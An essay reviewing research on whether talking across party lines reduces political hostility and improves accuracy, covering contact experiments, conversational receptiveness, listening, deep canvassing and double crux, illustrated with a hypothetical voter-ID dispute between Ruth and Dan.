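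People who have to announce a side look more certain and more divided than they are. For example, three of Ruth's neighbours think there is a 55% chance that a story is true, and the fourth, who has checked it, puts the chance at 5%. If they each have to call the story true or false, they split three to one in favour of true. But their probabilities average 42.5%, which correctly suggests that the story is more likely false.

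Paying people for accuracy probably helps, but it is not enough by itself, because it gives them a reason to find the best adviser without correcting mistaken beliefs about who that is. Both network experiments paid participants for accurate answers, and the participants learned. In the study by Marks and colleagues, participants also expected to earn more by doing well, yet they still overrated people who shared their politics.

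Payment may also discourage people from answering as partisans. *Do you really believe that?* compared people's attitudes on charged questions with estimates for which accurate answers earned money. About 15% of Republicans strongly rejected the statement that temperatures had risen over the past century, and about 30% of Democrats strongly rejected any link between an area's racial make-up and its crime rate. No such extreme groups appeared in the paid estimates. But the unpaid questions asked whether people agreed with a statement, while the paid ones asked them to estimate a figure, and a person can reject a statement because of what they think it implies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that paid estimates look less polarized, and weaker evidence that money made people more honest.

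These experiments give the strongest evidence that opponents learn from each other when they want to be right and exchange precise estimates on questions with a checkable answer. Mixing the two sides helps most when one side starts further from the truth, as conservatives did on the sea-ice question. Hiding people's politics probably helps too, but the evidence for this is weaker than the usual summary of the sea-ice experiment suggests. It also isn't essential, since *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi et al., 2017) finds that politically mixed teams write better Wikipedia articles, under rules that require editors to cite their sources.

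Hiding people's politics also has a drawback. A conservative who corrects her forecast without knowing that liberals helped her has no reason to trust or like liberals more afterwards. In the video conversations, people learned that an opponent was good company, but apparently not that the opponent was well informed. A visible record of who had been right might help people recognise when opponents are well informed, though participants in the study by Marks and colleagues had a short record of this kind and still underrated their opponents.

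## Does talking across party lines reduce hostility, and for how long?

The contact hypothesis predicts that people who enjoy an opponent's company will also become less hostile to the opponent's group. The psychologist Gordon Allport set out the idea in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), along with four conditions that make contact more likely to reduce hostility. The people should meet as equals, share a goal, need to cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities or custom. A football team recruited from two hostile neighbourhoods meets all four, because the players have the same standing, want to win, cannot win alone, and have a coach who wants them to get along.

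A political conversation between Ruth and Dan meets few of these conditions. They may be equals, but if they argue about voter ID, each may want to beat the other, and no authority has asked them to talk. Ruth would also have to extend her liking for Dan to millions of Republicans she has never met, but she may decide that he is an exception and dislike the rest as much as before.

### Talking about a perfect day

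Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls in two experiments. In the first, 478 people spent about twelve minutes describing their perfect day to a stranger. The researchers told only some of them that the stranger supported the other party, to test the effect of knowing that a pleasant stranger is an opponent.

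People who knew that their conversation partner supported the other party rated that party's voters 9 degrees warmer on a feeling thermometer than people who did not know. They were also more likely to think that the other party's voters respected their own side. Santoro and Broockman think that at most one of Allport's conditions, equal status, was present, so the other three do not seem necessary for a short-term effect.

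In the second experiment, with 338 people, some pairs again discussed their perfect day, some discussed what they liked about their own party, and others discussed what they disliked about the other party. The perfect-day conversations again made people warmer towards their opponents (by 0.41 standard deviations), but neither political topic had a statistically significant effect. People who explained what they liked about their own party felt less listened to.

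Conversations about the other party's faults went better than one might expect. They lasted about 18 minutes, compared with 14 for the others, and left people more convinced that talking across party lines is important. The estimated gain in warmth was 0.15 standard deviations, but with only about 85 people per topic, this could be chance or a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

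Neither experiment found much change in attitudes to democracy. For example, people who had warmed to their opponents were no more willing to vote against a candidate of their own party who broke democratic norms. Santoro and Broockman had expected this, because they reasoned that warmth towards the other party's voters would have to spread to its politicians before it changed these attitudes. They found no reliable sign that it did spread.

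### Why did political talk work in Philadelphia?

An earlier experiment found that political conversations do reduce hostility. *Talking across the political aisle isn't a cure-all* describes how Stecuła and Levendusky brought together more than 500 people from around Philadelphia in 2019, in libraries, schools and community centres. Participants read a short article saying that Democrats and Republicans agree on a surprising number of things, took turns to say whether they agreed with it, then discussed American politics more broadly. The groups talked for about 15 minutes, and hostility towards the other party fell by almost 20%. The book about the experiment, *We Need to Talk* (2021), reports that mixed-party groups became less hostile than both same-party groups that discussed politics and groups that discussed something else.

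The article may explain the different results. Reading about common ground can reduce hostility even without discussion, so Santoro and Broockman argue that the Philadelphia experiment does not show how much the conversation contributed. The results may also differ because people find it easier to discuss politics in a group, where they can have allies, than alone with an opponent.

But political talk can work without either. In *Partisan Group Threat and the Consequences of Cross-partisan Conversation*, Rossiter and Carlson (2022) deliberately recruited Democrats and Republicans at a bad time, just after Joe Biden's inauguration in January 2021, when 85% of the Republicans in their study said they felt more like losers than winners in politics. Participants learned their partner's party, read a brief overview of the 2020 election, and discussed it online in pairs for eight minutes. People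 in the control group worked alone, writing a short essay about the election.

Those who talked became 6.2 degrees warmer towards the other party than those who wrote. Rossiter and Carlson had expected Republicans to warm less, because people who feel that their group is under threat tend to vilify the other side. They detected no difference between the parties, although with 578 participants they could have missed a modest one. The conversations did not change people's views of how well officials had run the election.

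### Does disagreement spoil the effect?

The topic of conversation is a third possible explanation. Santoro and Broockman's political pairs discussed the party they preferred, the one thing they were certain to disagree about. Opponents who discuss a particular issue may find that they agree.

De Jong (2024), in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, matched 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute text chats about immigration or redistribution. Each person could see the other's party and opinion throughout. He assigned partners at random, so some pairs agreed on the issue and others disagreed strongly. On average, the chats raised sympathy for the other party's supporters by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. Each step of disagreement on a five-point opinion scale reduced the gain by about 0.3 points, so people at opposite ends of the scale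 gained little or nothing. However, the true reduction per step could be anywhere from close to zero to twice that estimate.

Many of these opponents had little to argue about. In 49% of the chats, both people expressed only agreement, and in another 27% they disagreed but found some common ground. Before the chats, Conservatives also gave more moderate answers when they knew their partner would see them than they had given in private a few days earlier, especially if they were about to discuss immigration. This may have kept the chats friendly, but it also gave Labour voters a slightly false idea of what Conservatives think.

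Disagreement did less harm in Germany, where people had more time. In *How In-Person Conversations Shape Political Polarization*, Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2023) studied Germany Talks, a newspaper initiative that matched strangers for private meetings about divisive political questions. The organisers sent each person a short introduction to their match, and the two could contact each other only if both accepted. Among people who accepted first, the researchers compared those whose partner then accepted with those whose partner did not. Everyone compared had therefore wanted to talk, and their partner's response determined whether they could. Partners might still have preferred certain kinds of people, so the researchers adjusted statistically for what the introductions revealed.

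A week after the official meeting day, people matched with someone who held opposing views had less negative attitudes towards political opponents, by 0.27 standard deviations. Pairs were more likely to discuss a topic if they disagreed about it, and pairs who disagreed more talked for longer, but their opinions did not move closer together. People matched with someone who shared their views became more extreme, by 0.15 standard deviations, as Sunstein's law of group polarization predicts. Fang and colleagues also found that a bad meeting could cancel or reverse the benefit.

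*The role of topic choice in cross-partisan conversations* reports the broadest test of topics. Democrats and Republicans talked over video about topics that varied systematically in how political they were and how much people disagreed about them. Some topics led to better conversations than others, but no measure of how political a topic was predicted which conversations went well. The assigned topic explained only 2% of the variation in results.

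That may understate how much topics matter. Suppose the change in people's warmth after a conversation has a standard deviation of 15 degrees. If topics explain 2% of the variance, the average effects of different topics have a standard deviation of about 2 degrees. This is small compared with the differences between individuals, but an organiser who hopes for an average gain of 5 degrees would still want to choose a good topic. The experiment's more useful result is that avoiding politics is not enough to find one. People who felt heard by their partner tended to have better results, although those who already liked their partner may have been quicker to feel heard.

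Political talk therefore usually reduces hostility, at least when both people have agreed to take part. Santoro and Broockman's result is the exception. Their prompts may have been unusually bad, since asking Ruth to praise the Democrats to a Republican invites a speech rather than a conversation. They also compared political talk with a pleasant chat, whereas Rossiter and Carlson's control group wrote alone and de Jong's had not yet talked to anyone. If any friendly chat briefly improves people's feelings about others, Santoro and Broockman's comparison would make the effect of political talk look smaller. But de Jong found that sympathy for the supporters of other parties hardly changed, which is evidence against a general improvement in mood.

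### Opponents who agree and allies who disagree

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, propose that a conversation reduces hostility most when the other person's opinion isn't what people expect from their party. This is hard to test with human pairs, because people usually agree with members of their own party and disagree with members of the other. They therefore had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each choose an issue, describe their position, and discuss it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. They varied the chatbot's party and opinion separately, so that it spoke as a supporter of either party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

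The table compares each group with people who talked to an ally who agreed with them:

| Chatbot's role | Change in affective polarization (points) | Change in satisfaction with the conversation (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 |
| Ally who disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 |
| Opponent who disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 |

The agreeing opponent had the largest effect, as Kim and colleagues predicted. The result for the disagreeing opponent is less certain, because it disappeared when they counted only participants who correctly identified the chatbot's position. They also instructed the chatbot to stay civil, and a human opponent might not be.

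The agreeing opponent and the disagreeing ally reduced polarization in different ways. People who talked to an agreeing opponent became 4.3 degrees warmer towards the other party, while those who talked to a disagreeing ally mainly became cooler towards their own, by 2.3 degrees. A lower polarization score can therefore mean that people like their own party less, not that they like the other party more. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, where the chatbot imitated a typical opponent, affective polarization fell by 6.2 points among Democrats and 5.2 among Republicans. Warmth towards people's own party fell by only about one degree, so that was not the main reason for the improvement.

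The explanation fits what Bayes' rule implies about party spokesmen, because Ruth has more reason to change her mind about Republicans when one unexpectedly agrees with her than when one disagrees.

However, she may not end up with a more accurate view of the other party. People who talked to a chatbot playing an opponent who agreed with them came to see the other party as about 11 points closer to their own position, on a 100-point scale. But the chatbot agreed with everyone in that group, so it would have given the same impression to someone whose position almost no opponents share. These participants came to like their opponents more, but the experiment does not show that they understood them better.

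Participants became less hostile even though their own positions did not change. Their ratings also suggest why such conversations are rare. They were most satisfied with a supporter of their own party who agreed with them, and least willing to have another discussion with the other party's supporters after meeting one who disagreed.

### The people who avoid these conversations

Most of these studies rely on people who are willing to talk to a stranger, often an opponent. The most hostile people may decline. If talking would make them more hostile, the results would overstate how much hostility would fall if everyone took part.

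Blattner and Rasocha (2025), in *Breaking the Bubble*, recruited Brazilians through advertisements that did not mention politics and asked more than 5,000 of them how much they would have to be paid to discuss politics for half an hour with someone from the other side. The average answer was 45 reais (about $8), twice as much as they wanted for the same conversation with an ally. Most people (63%) expected a hostile confrontation with someone from the other side, compared with 9% for an ally. The most hostile people were the most pessimistic and the most eager to avoid the conversation.

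Blattner and Rasocha then offered 104 reais, about twice the daily minimum wage, which roughly 80% of people would accept. They assigned some of these people to have a video conversation about policy and others to watch a short film about cooking or travel. Before the call, each person read a profile of their partner that included the partner's political opinions and what made them happy or worried. Nobody moderated the conversation.

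The conversations went much better than people had predicted. More than 40% of those assigned to talk stayed for over an hour, although they had to stay only 30 minutes to be paid, and 81% were interested in meeting their partner again. The gap between how warmly people rated their own side and the other side was over 25% smaller than in the control group. Blattner and Rasocha also asked people, who knew that some of their choices would be carried out, to choose who should receive a cash transfer. In the control group, 11% preferred to give the money to a well-off ally rather than an opponent in poverty, compared with 4% of those who had talked.

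The conversations reduced hostility more than twice as much among people who had started with above-average hostility. Part of the difference may be that these people had more room to improve. Blattner and Rasocha attribute it to greater surprise. Hostile people rated their conversations slightly worse than others did, but they had expected far worse. Hostility also fell at least as much among people matched with a hostile partner as among everyone else.

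Blattner and Rasocha call this a "segregation trap", in which the people who would benefit most from a conversation avoid it because they wrongly expect it to go badly. Payment can get many of them to take part, but about a fifth of people wanted more than 104 reais to do so, and the experiment cannot show how they would have reacted to a conversation. A short video in which earlier participants described their conversations reduced hostility among this group, at least in the short run.

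The participants also said they had learned more about their partner's political positions than people had predicted, but a test of their knowledge would be stronger evidence.

### How large the effects are, and how quickly they fade

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), by Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood, combines the results of 77 treatments from 25 studies. On average, a treatment reduced hostility towards the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, 75% of this reduction disappeared within a week, which would leave about 1.4 points, and almost none remained after two weeks.

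Holliday and his co-authors also tried to make the effects larger or longer-lasting. In one experiment, with 3,500 people, they gave participants several treatments in one sitting. In another, with more than 5,000, they repeated a treatment over time. Neither approach produced a substantially larger or longer-lasting effect.

Besides conversations, these averages cover treatments such as corrections of false beliefs about opponents and appeals for civility from party leaders, which take a few minutes and need no second participant. Holliday and his co-authors still consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool, although it is hard to provide for millions of people. Their booster experiment therefore does not rule out that Ruth would benefit from talking to Dan every week.

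Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison of short treatments, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They invited ideas from academics and campaigners, received 252, and tested 25 of them on 32,059 Americans. Twenty-three of the treatments reduced hostility, by up to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. The most effective was a video showing friendly contact between people with different political beliefs. Watching a good conversation may therefore reduce hostility by much of the amount that having one does, at least for a while.

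The treatments that reduced hostility most were generally not the ones that most improved democratic attitudes. Only six of the 25 reduced support for undemocratic practices, and the most effective of these corrected false beliefs about what opponents think of democracy. But treatments that made people less hostile also tended to make them less willing to support undemocratic candidates. Santoro and Broockman found no such effect, but they had a few hundred participants and could have missed a small one.

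Conversations vary a good deal in how long their effects last:

| Study | Conversation | Hostility soon afterwards | Hostility at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossiter and Carlson | 8 minutes online about the election | 6.2 degrees warmer towards opponents | 4.5 degrees warmer after three days |
| Stecuła and Levendusky | 15 minutes in a group about politics | Almost 20% lower | Still lower after a week |
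| De Jong | 10 minutes of text chat about an issue | 1.2 points more sympathy (11-point scale) | No detectable effect after two to three weeks |
| Kim and colleagues | Up to four exchanges with an agreeing opponent | 5.3 points less affective polarization | No detectable effect after a month |
| Santoro and Broockman | 12 minutes of video about a perfect day | 9 degrees warmer towards opponents | No effect after three months |
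| Blattner and Rasocha | At least 30 minutes of video about policy | Gap in warmth over 25% smaller | Smaller effect, still present after three months |

The Brazilian conversations were the longest in the table, and their effect lasted longest. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* reports that Braghieri and colleagues' conversations about policy facts also had an effect that lasted three months. These studies also differed in their participants, countries and measures, so the length and substance of the conversations may not be why the effects lasted. Blattner and Rasocha surveyed people repeatedly and asked them to recall their conversation, which may have kept it fresh in their minds, whereas Santoro and Broockman's follow-up survey did not mention the conversation.

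An even longer format is the Red/Blue workshop run by Braver Angels, an American organisation that draws on methods from marriage counselling. Participants spend most of the time with their own side, discussing their party's values and faults while the other side listens, rather than debating policy with their opponents. A team including Robert Blair and Jessica Gottlieb tested the workshops in a randomized trial on four college campuses, which the two describe in an interview with Leaver in *Q&A with Members Series*. About ten days later, participants were less polarized, both in what they said and on a test of automatic associations. They saw the other side as less extreme and more varied, but their political opinions had not changed.

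Six months later, the effects on feelings had faded, but participants were still doing more to support efforts against polarization. Any lasting effect is notable because those six months included the start of the pandemic, nationwide protests over racial justice and a bitter presidential election. Braver Angels responded by planning a series of workshops and other contacts, because it believed one workshop could not protect people from constant hostile messages.

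Part of the fading may come from how people answer a feeling thermometer. Suppose Ruth rates Republicans by averaging her feelings about the ten who come to mind. These are usually politicians, and she would give each of them a 20. Just after a good conversation with Dan, a Republican, he is one of the ten and she gives him an 80, so her average rises to 26. A month later she is thinking only of politicians again, and her answer returns to 20. This can happen even if she likes Dan as much as ever and hasn't changed her mind about anyone else.

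If this is right, a conversation will have a lasting effect mainly when it leads to more conversations. Some evidence suggests that it can. In de Jong's study, people were still more willing to discuss politics with opponents two to three weeks later, after the increase in sympathy had gone. In Brazil, the conversations increased interest in talking to opponents outside the experiment, especially among people who had been keen to avoid them. None of these studies shows how many people went on to have such conversations, and people who seldom meet opponents will have few chances to, even if they are willing.

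### Can friendliness blunt a justified grievance?

Less hostility is not always an improvement. If one group treats another unfairly, friendly contact could make the second group more trusting without making the first any fairer.

In *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), Tamar Saguy and colleagues divided students into two groups and gave one the power to distribute course credits. Before that group distributed them, members of the two groups talked about either what they had in common or their differences. The students without power expected a fairer share after talking about what they had in common, but those with power favoured their own group just as much after either conversation. In a second study, Arab citizens of Israel who had more friendly contact with Jews tended to see Jews as fairer and to support social change less.

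A survey of nearly 13,000 people in 69 countries, published by Tabea Hässler and colleagues in 2020, had more mixed results. Ethnic and sexual minorities who had more contact with the majority generally supported change towards equality less, but were more willing to work with the majority for equality. Majority members who had more contact with minorities supported change more. Contact may therefore reduce the anger behind a movement while bringing it more allies. The survey cannot establish whether contact changed people's views, since majority members who already favour equality may seek out minority friends.

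The objection applies less directly to political parties. Santoro and Broockman point out that people choose their party but not their race or ethnicity, which often comes with lasting inequalities of power. Democrats and Republicans also take turns in government, so neither holds power over the other permanently. But a policy can still harm one person in a conversation far more than the other. An immigrant who fears deportation and a citizen who supports it are not equals in that dispute, even if they enjoy talking about their perfect days.

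There is little sign that conversations between supporters of opposing parties make people abandon their complaints. Participants became less hostile in Britain and Germany, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, without changing their political opinions. After the 2020 election, Republicans who talked to a Democrat became warmer but no more confident that officials had run the election well. The complaint that the election was badly run was largely mistaken, but it is a useful test, because if friendliness weakens justified complaints, it should presumably weaken mistaken ones too. In Brazil, the conversations reduced support for anti-democratic practices, such as letting politicians on one's own side ignore court rulings. They also led the most hostile people to place themselves slightly nearer the centre of the left-right scale, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and to take less extreme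 positions on policy. These people may have become more moderate because they learned something or because they lost some of their resolve.

These studies mostly measured opinions rather than political action. After a pleasant evening with Dan, Ruth could still think a voter ID law unfair but be less inclined to spend her weekends campaigning against it. Researchers would need to follow people for months to find out whether they protest, donate or volunteer less after such conversations.

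Until then, the objection is a reason to be careful about which conversations to encourage. Talking about a perfect day made people warmest, but it directs attention to what people share and away from what divides them, like the conversations that worried Saguy and colleagues. Talking about the other party's faults lets people state their complaints. Santoro and Broockman reviewed some of the recordings of these conversations and found that people often agreed with criticisms of their own party. A Republican who hears a Democrat admit a fault learns something about Democrats without having to drop the complaint.

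## Which ways of speaking and listening help?

Whether a complaint starts a quarrel depends partly on how the speaker words it and how the other person listens. Researchers and practitioners have proposed many techniques for speaking and listening. Some make opponents like each other more, some make people feel more open, and a few change opinions. Hardly any studies have checked whether these techniques make people's beliefs more accurate.

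### Sounding receptive

Conversational receptiveness means using language that shows you are engaging with an opposing view. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) trained a computer program to recognise the wording that makes a writer seem receptive to people who disagree. In *Ways to keep talking — and maybe find way forward — amid riven times*, Minson (2026) summarises the results with the acronym HEAR, which stands for hedging claims, emphasising agreement, acknowledging the other person's view by restating it, and reframing points in positive terms. She also advises against "because" and "therefore", which can sound condescending.

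Suppose Dan says he supports a voter ID law and Ruth replies, "That's ridiculous. Nobody is stealing votes. You just don't want poor people to vote." A receptive reply would be, "You want to be sure nobody cancels your vote by cheating, and I want that too. Audits have found very few illegal ballots, so I think the bigger risk is to eligible people who have no ID. How would you protect them?"

Ruth has restated Dan's concern, named a point of agreement, softened her judgement with "I think" and dropped the accusation. She still says fraud is rare. Her final question, which she adds to the four steps, invites Dan to tell her something she doesn't know.

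*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* reports experiments in which liberals and conservatives replied to a political opponent, some of them after a short lesson in receptiveness. Opponents then rated how trustworthy, reasonable and likeable the writers were, and how much they wanted to interact with them again. Trained writers averaged 3.16 on a five-point scale and untrained ones 2.62. Ratings of other people with the writer's politics hardly rose, from 2.21 to 2.29. Opponents who wrote back also became more receptive, by about a seventh as much as the lesson had changed the original writers.

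These experiments did not test whether anyone changed their mind about politics. *Beyond persuasion* (Minson, Hagmann and Luo, 2023) did study persuasion, in conversations between supporters of COVID-19 vaccines and people hesitant about them. Supporters who had learned the technique were as persuasive as those told to be as persuasive as possible, which could mean that both approaches worked or neither did. According to Civic Science Fellows' *Words that Can Bridge Divides* (2026), the researchers never managed to show that receptiveness led more people to get vaccinated.

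The higher ratings could still help people learn, since distrust was the obstacle in Braghieri and colleagues' conversations. Suppose Dan's receptive wording raises Ruth's estimate of how often he is right from 60% to 70%. If he then disagrees with her, her credence falls from 0.80 to 0.63 instead of 0.73. This is an improvement if Dan is right 70% of the time. But the same wording might raise her trust in someone who is usually wrong, so it helps only where people underrate their opponents. The raters may also have meant that the writers seemed honest, rather than well informed.

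Hedging can also hide how sure a speaker is. If Ruth is 95% sure that fraud is rare but says "perhaps fraud is rare", Dan may think she is only 60% sure and learn less from her than he could. Hedges may also do little to improve writers' ratings. In an exploratory analysis of the training experiments, words such as "perhaps" accounted for only 1% of the improvement in ratings, compared with 27% for expressions of agreement and 13% for acknowledgement. Words such as "because" also made almost no difference. Ruth can therefore probably state well-supported facts plainly and give her reasons, as long as she also shows that she has understood Dan.

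The experiment in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* also suggests that people should keep giving evidence. Using evidence rather than emotion raised the chance of a high-quality reply by six percentage points. A respectful counterargument raised it by nine points, and signalling a willingness to compromise raised it by five. Mentioning one's party lowered the chance, whichever party it was.

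People may not try to speak or listen differently if they think the other side doesn't want to listen. Collins, Dorison and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,614 adults for *Underestimating Counterparts’ Learning Goals Impairs Conflictual Conversations*. Participants consistently thought their opponents were less willing than they were to learn about opposing views, and those who thought this also expected worse conversations. A short message saying that opponents were willing to learn made people less contemptuous of them and more willing to talk, both in American politics and in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Some participants may have exaggerated their own willingness to learn, in which case they were partly right about their opponents.

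A Harvard investigation later concluded that Francesca Gino, a co-author of both this 2022 paper and the 2020 paper on receptiveness, had committed research misconduct in other work. She denies it. Many Co-Authors' *Living #2* (2023), her co-authors' account of the data behind the 2022 paper, reports that she collected none of the data and that they have reproduced all the results. That audit does not cover the 2020 paper, but the later training experiments, with new participants, also found that receptive writers made a better impression.

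### Listening well

High-quality listening means paying attention, trying to understand and not judging. In theory, speakers who feel safe stop defending themselves and start to examine their own views. Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025), in *Harmony in Political Discourse?*, tested this in three experiments. Participants recalled a conversation with a supporter of the other party in the first and imagined one in the second. In the third they watched a video of someone listening to a story that had nothing to do with politics, then imagined a political conversation with a similar listener. The table compares good listeners with the control condition, which in the third experiment was a moderately good listener:

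| Experiment | Openness during the conversation (1–9) | Willingness to interact with opponents (1–9) | Feelings about opponents (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 5.8 against 4.4 | 5.3 against 5.0 | 3.6 against 3.5 |
| Imagined | 6.5 against 5.0 | 4.9 against 4.4 | 3.1 against 3.0 |
| Imagined after a video | 5.4 against 4.0 | 4.8 against 4.6 | 3.4 against 3.5 |

Good listening made people feel much more open (0.74 standard deviations across the three experiments) and slightly more willing to interact with opponents (0.20), but did not change how they felt about those opponents (0.03).

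Itzchakov and colleagues asked about political leanings only before the listening task, so their claim that listening left political attitudes unchanged can refer only to feelings about the other side. In their third experiment, people who imagined a good listener reported slightly more change in their attitudes (0.24 standard deviations), although such reports are unreliable.

The participants in these experiments did not talk to anyone. They recalled or imagined a conversation and rated their openness by how well words such as "curious" described them in it. People who have just read about an attentive, friendly listener will expect to feel curious, but they may feel different when a real opponent attacks something they care about.

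In *Listen for a change?* (2025), Santoro, Broockman and two colleagues tested the effects of good listening in live video conversations about immigration. Hearing a personal story changed people's attitudes, and the change was still there weeks later. When the storyteller also listened well, people thought better of the storyteller, but the story was no more persuasive.

However, these studies tested whether being listened to persuades the speaker. None tested what the listener learned, although the listener is the person best placed to learn. If Dan talks for ten minutes about why he distrusts mail ballots, Ruth can understand him better even if he doesn't change his mind.

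### Stories and deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, a campaign volunteer has a longer conversation with a voter instead of giving the short pitch that most volunteers use. The volunteer asks for the voter's opinion without judging it, tells a story about someone the issue affects, and asks about the voter's own experiences. For example, recalling a time when they needed help might lead voters to see an immigrant's situation differently.

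In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) describe three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. In the first, conversations that used only arguments had no effect, but conversations that added a non-judgmental exchange of stories reduced both prejudice and opposition to policies that would help immigrants for at least four months. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 501 voters in Miami, conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

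The immigration experiment had a small average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, which would be 2 points on a 100-point scale if voters' attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 points. But few brief conversations have any effect on opinions that lasts for months. In *Hear This*, Monbiot (2026) cites Kalla and Broockman's estimate that ordinary campaign contact and advertising in American general elections have an average effect of zero on how people vote, though this estimate doesn't cover how they feel about a minority.

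In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (2021), Emily Kubin and colleagues studied what makes people respect an opponent, rather than what persuades them. Their 15 studies included conversations about guns, comments on YouTube videos about abortion, and 137 interviews from Fox News and CNN. People respected opponents more when those opponents supported their views with personal experiences, especially of harm, than with facts, although they had expected facts to earn respect. For example, someone who opposes guns because a stray bullet hit her daughter seems rational even to people who disagree with her.

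A story can earn respect without being good evidence about how common a problem is. If officials wrongly turn away one voter in 10,000, 500 people in a state with five million voters will have a true story about it. A true story disproves the claim that something never happens, and it can explain why a person cares about an issue. To judge whether a law is a good idea, Ruth and Dan also need to know how many such cases there are.

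### When only one side is supposed to change

A deep canvasser may learn a lot about voters, such as why a man who lost his job resents immigrants. But the campaign has already decided which policy is right and judges a conversation by whether the voter moved towards it. Nothing the voter says is likely to change the campaign's position.

This kind of canvassing isn't mutual learning, even when both people enjoy the conversation and the voter learns something. An opposing campaign could use the same method with stories about crimes committed by immigrants, and a voter who heard from both might end up agreeing with whichever told the better story. For the canvasser and the voter to learn from each other, the canvasser would also have to be willing to change their mind. A campaign could partly achieve this by collecting voters' objections and dropping policies it could not defend against them.

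The Minnesota Council of Churches gives participants more equal roles in its Respectful Conversations, which bring together people with different views for about three hours. Trained facilitators ask everyone for personal stories and don't try to change anyone's mind. Stanford Impact Labs' *Deep Dialogue Works—But Can It Work Even Better?* reports that after ten of these events, people felt more liking, empathy and understanding for those they disagreed with. But only 259 of about 750 participants filled in usable forms both before and after, and there was no comparison group of people who didn't attend. Participants also rated their own understanding, and people can easily think they understand someone when they don't.

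### Finding the source of a disagreement

You can check whether you understand someone by asking them. In the early 1950s, the psychologist Carl Rogers proposed a rule that people in an argument can make their own point only after restating the last speaker's view to that speaker's satisfaction. If Ruth says, "You think Democrats want non-citizens to vote," Dan can reply that he actually thinks officials are careless, and she will stop arguing against something he doesn't believe.

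The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a harder check, the "ideological Turing test", in 2011. Ruth answers political questions as she thinks a Republican would, and Republican judges try to tell her answers from those of real Republicans. If they do no better than chance, she passes. The test is better than her own impression of how well she understands Republicans, but it tests whether she can imitate a typical Republican, and Dan may not be typical. She could also learn the right phrases without seeing why anyone finds them convincing.

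Double crux is a technique for finding something that two people who disagree can investigate. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning. A belief is a crux if finding out that it was wrong would change your mind about the main question. The two people look for a statement that they disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. In *Navigating Moral Disagreements* (2016), the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi similarly recommends asking yourself, "What would cause me to change my view on this?"

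Suppose Dan supports a voter ID law and Ruth opposes it. Dan says the law would make people trust elections more. Ruth agrees but would oppose it anyway, so this isn't a crux for her. She says the law would block some eligible voters. Dan already accepts this, so there is nothing to investigate. She then asks how many would be too many, and Dan says he would drop his support if the law blocked more eligible voters than illegal ballots. Ruth says she would support the law if it blocked fewer. She is 90% sure that it would block more eligible voters than illegal ballots, while Dan puts the chance at 20%, so they have found a double crux.

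They agree to look at records from a neighbouring county that has a similar law. These show that officials turned away 140 eligible voters in the last election, and that they had found 6 illegal ballots in the election before the law. The records leave out people who stayed at home and fraud that nobody noticed, so they don't settle the question. But Ruth and Dan agree that such figures are eight times as likely if the law turns away more voters than it stops illegal ballots. By Bayes' rule, their credences change as follows:

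| | Ruth | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the law is good if it turns away more voters than it stops illegal ballots | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Credence that the law is good if it doesn't | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Credence that it turns away more, before seeing the records | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Credence that it turns away more, after seeing the records | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Overall credence that the law is good, before | 0.17 | 0.75 |
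| Overall credence that the law is good, after | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The gap between them shrinks from 0.58 to 0.29, and Dan now thinks the law is more likely bad than good. If they had spent the hour on whether the law increases trust in elections, neither would have changed their mind, because they already agreed about that.

The search can also reveal that the disagreement is mainly about values. Dan, for example, might have said he would keep the law even if it turned away 50 voters for every illegal ballot it stopped.

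Many political opinions have no single crux. If Dan has five reasons for supporting the law and any three would be enough, he can give up one of them and still support it. People may also be wrong about what would change their minds, or may find a new reason to keep their view when the evidence goes against them. The technique works best for two people who already want to know the answer, and they could perhaps have had a productive conversation without it.

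There is very little controlled evidence for any of these techniques. The case for double crux rests mostly on reports from people who teach or practise it, and no well-known randomized trial has tested whether it makes opponents' beliefs more accurate than ordinary conversation does. Caplan's test can measure understanding, but this doesn't show that practising for it improves a later conversation. Restating has some indirect support from the receptiveness experiments, where acknowledging an opponent's view improved how the opponent rated the writer. The techniques are still reasonable to try, because they are easy to try and the reasoning behind them is sound.

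### Making it cheaper to concede

Even after finding a crux, Dan may not want to admit that the evidence went against him. Al-Gharbi's review recommends making this easier to admit. If Ruth says that only racists support voter ID laws, Dan cannot concede a point about the law without seeming to admit that he was a racist. She should criticise the law without attacking his motives. She could also talk to him in private, away from his allies.

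Al-Gharbi also suggests agreeing on the facts before discussing what to do about them. Someone who thinks that accepting climate change means accepting large government programmes has a reason to resist the science. Starting with the facts may not work if the other person can guess which policy they will be used to support. Ruth could address this by telling Dan at the start that he can accept that fraud is rare and still favour an ID law with free cards.

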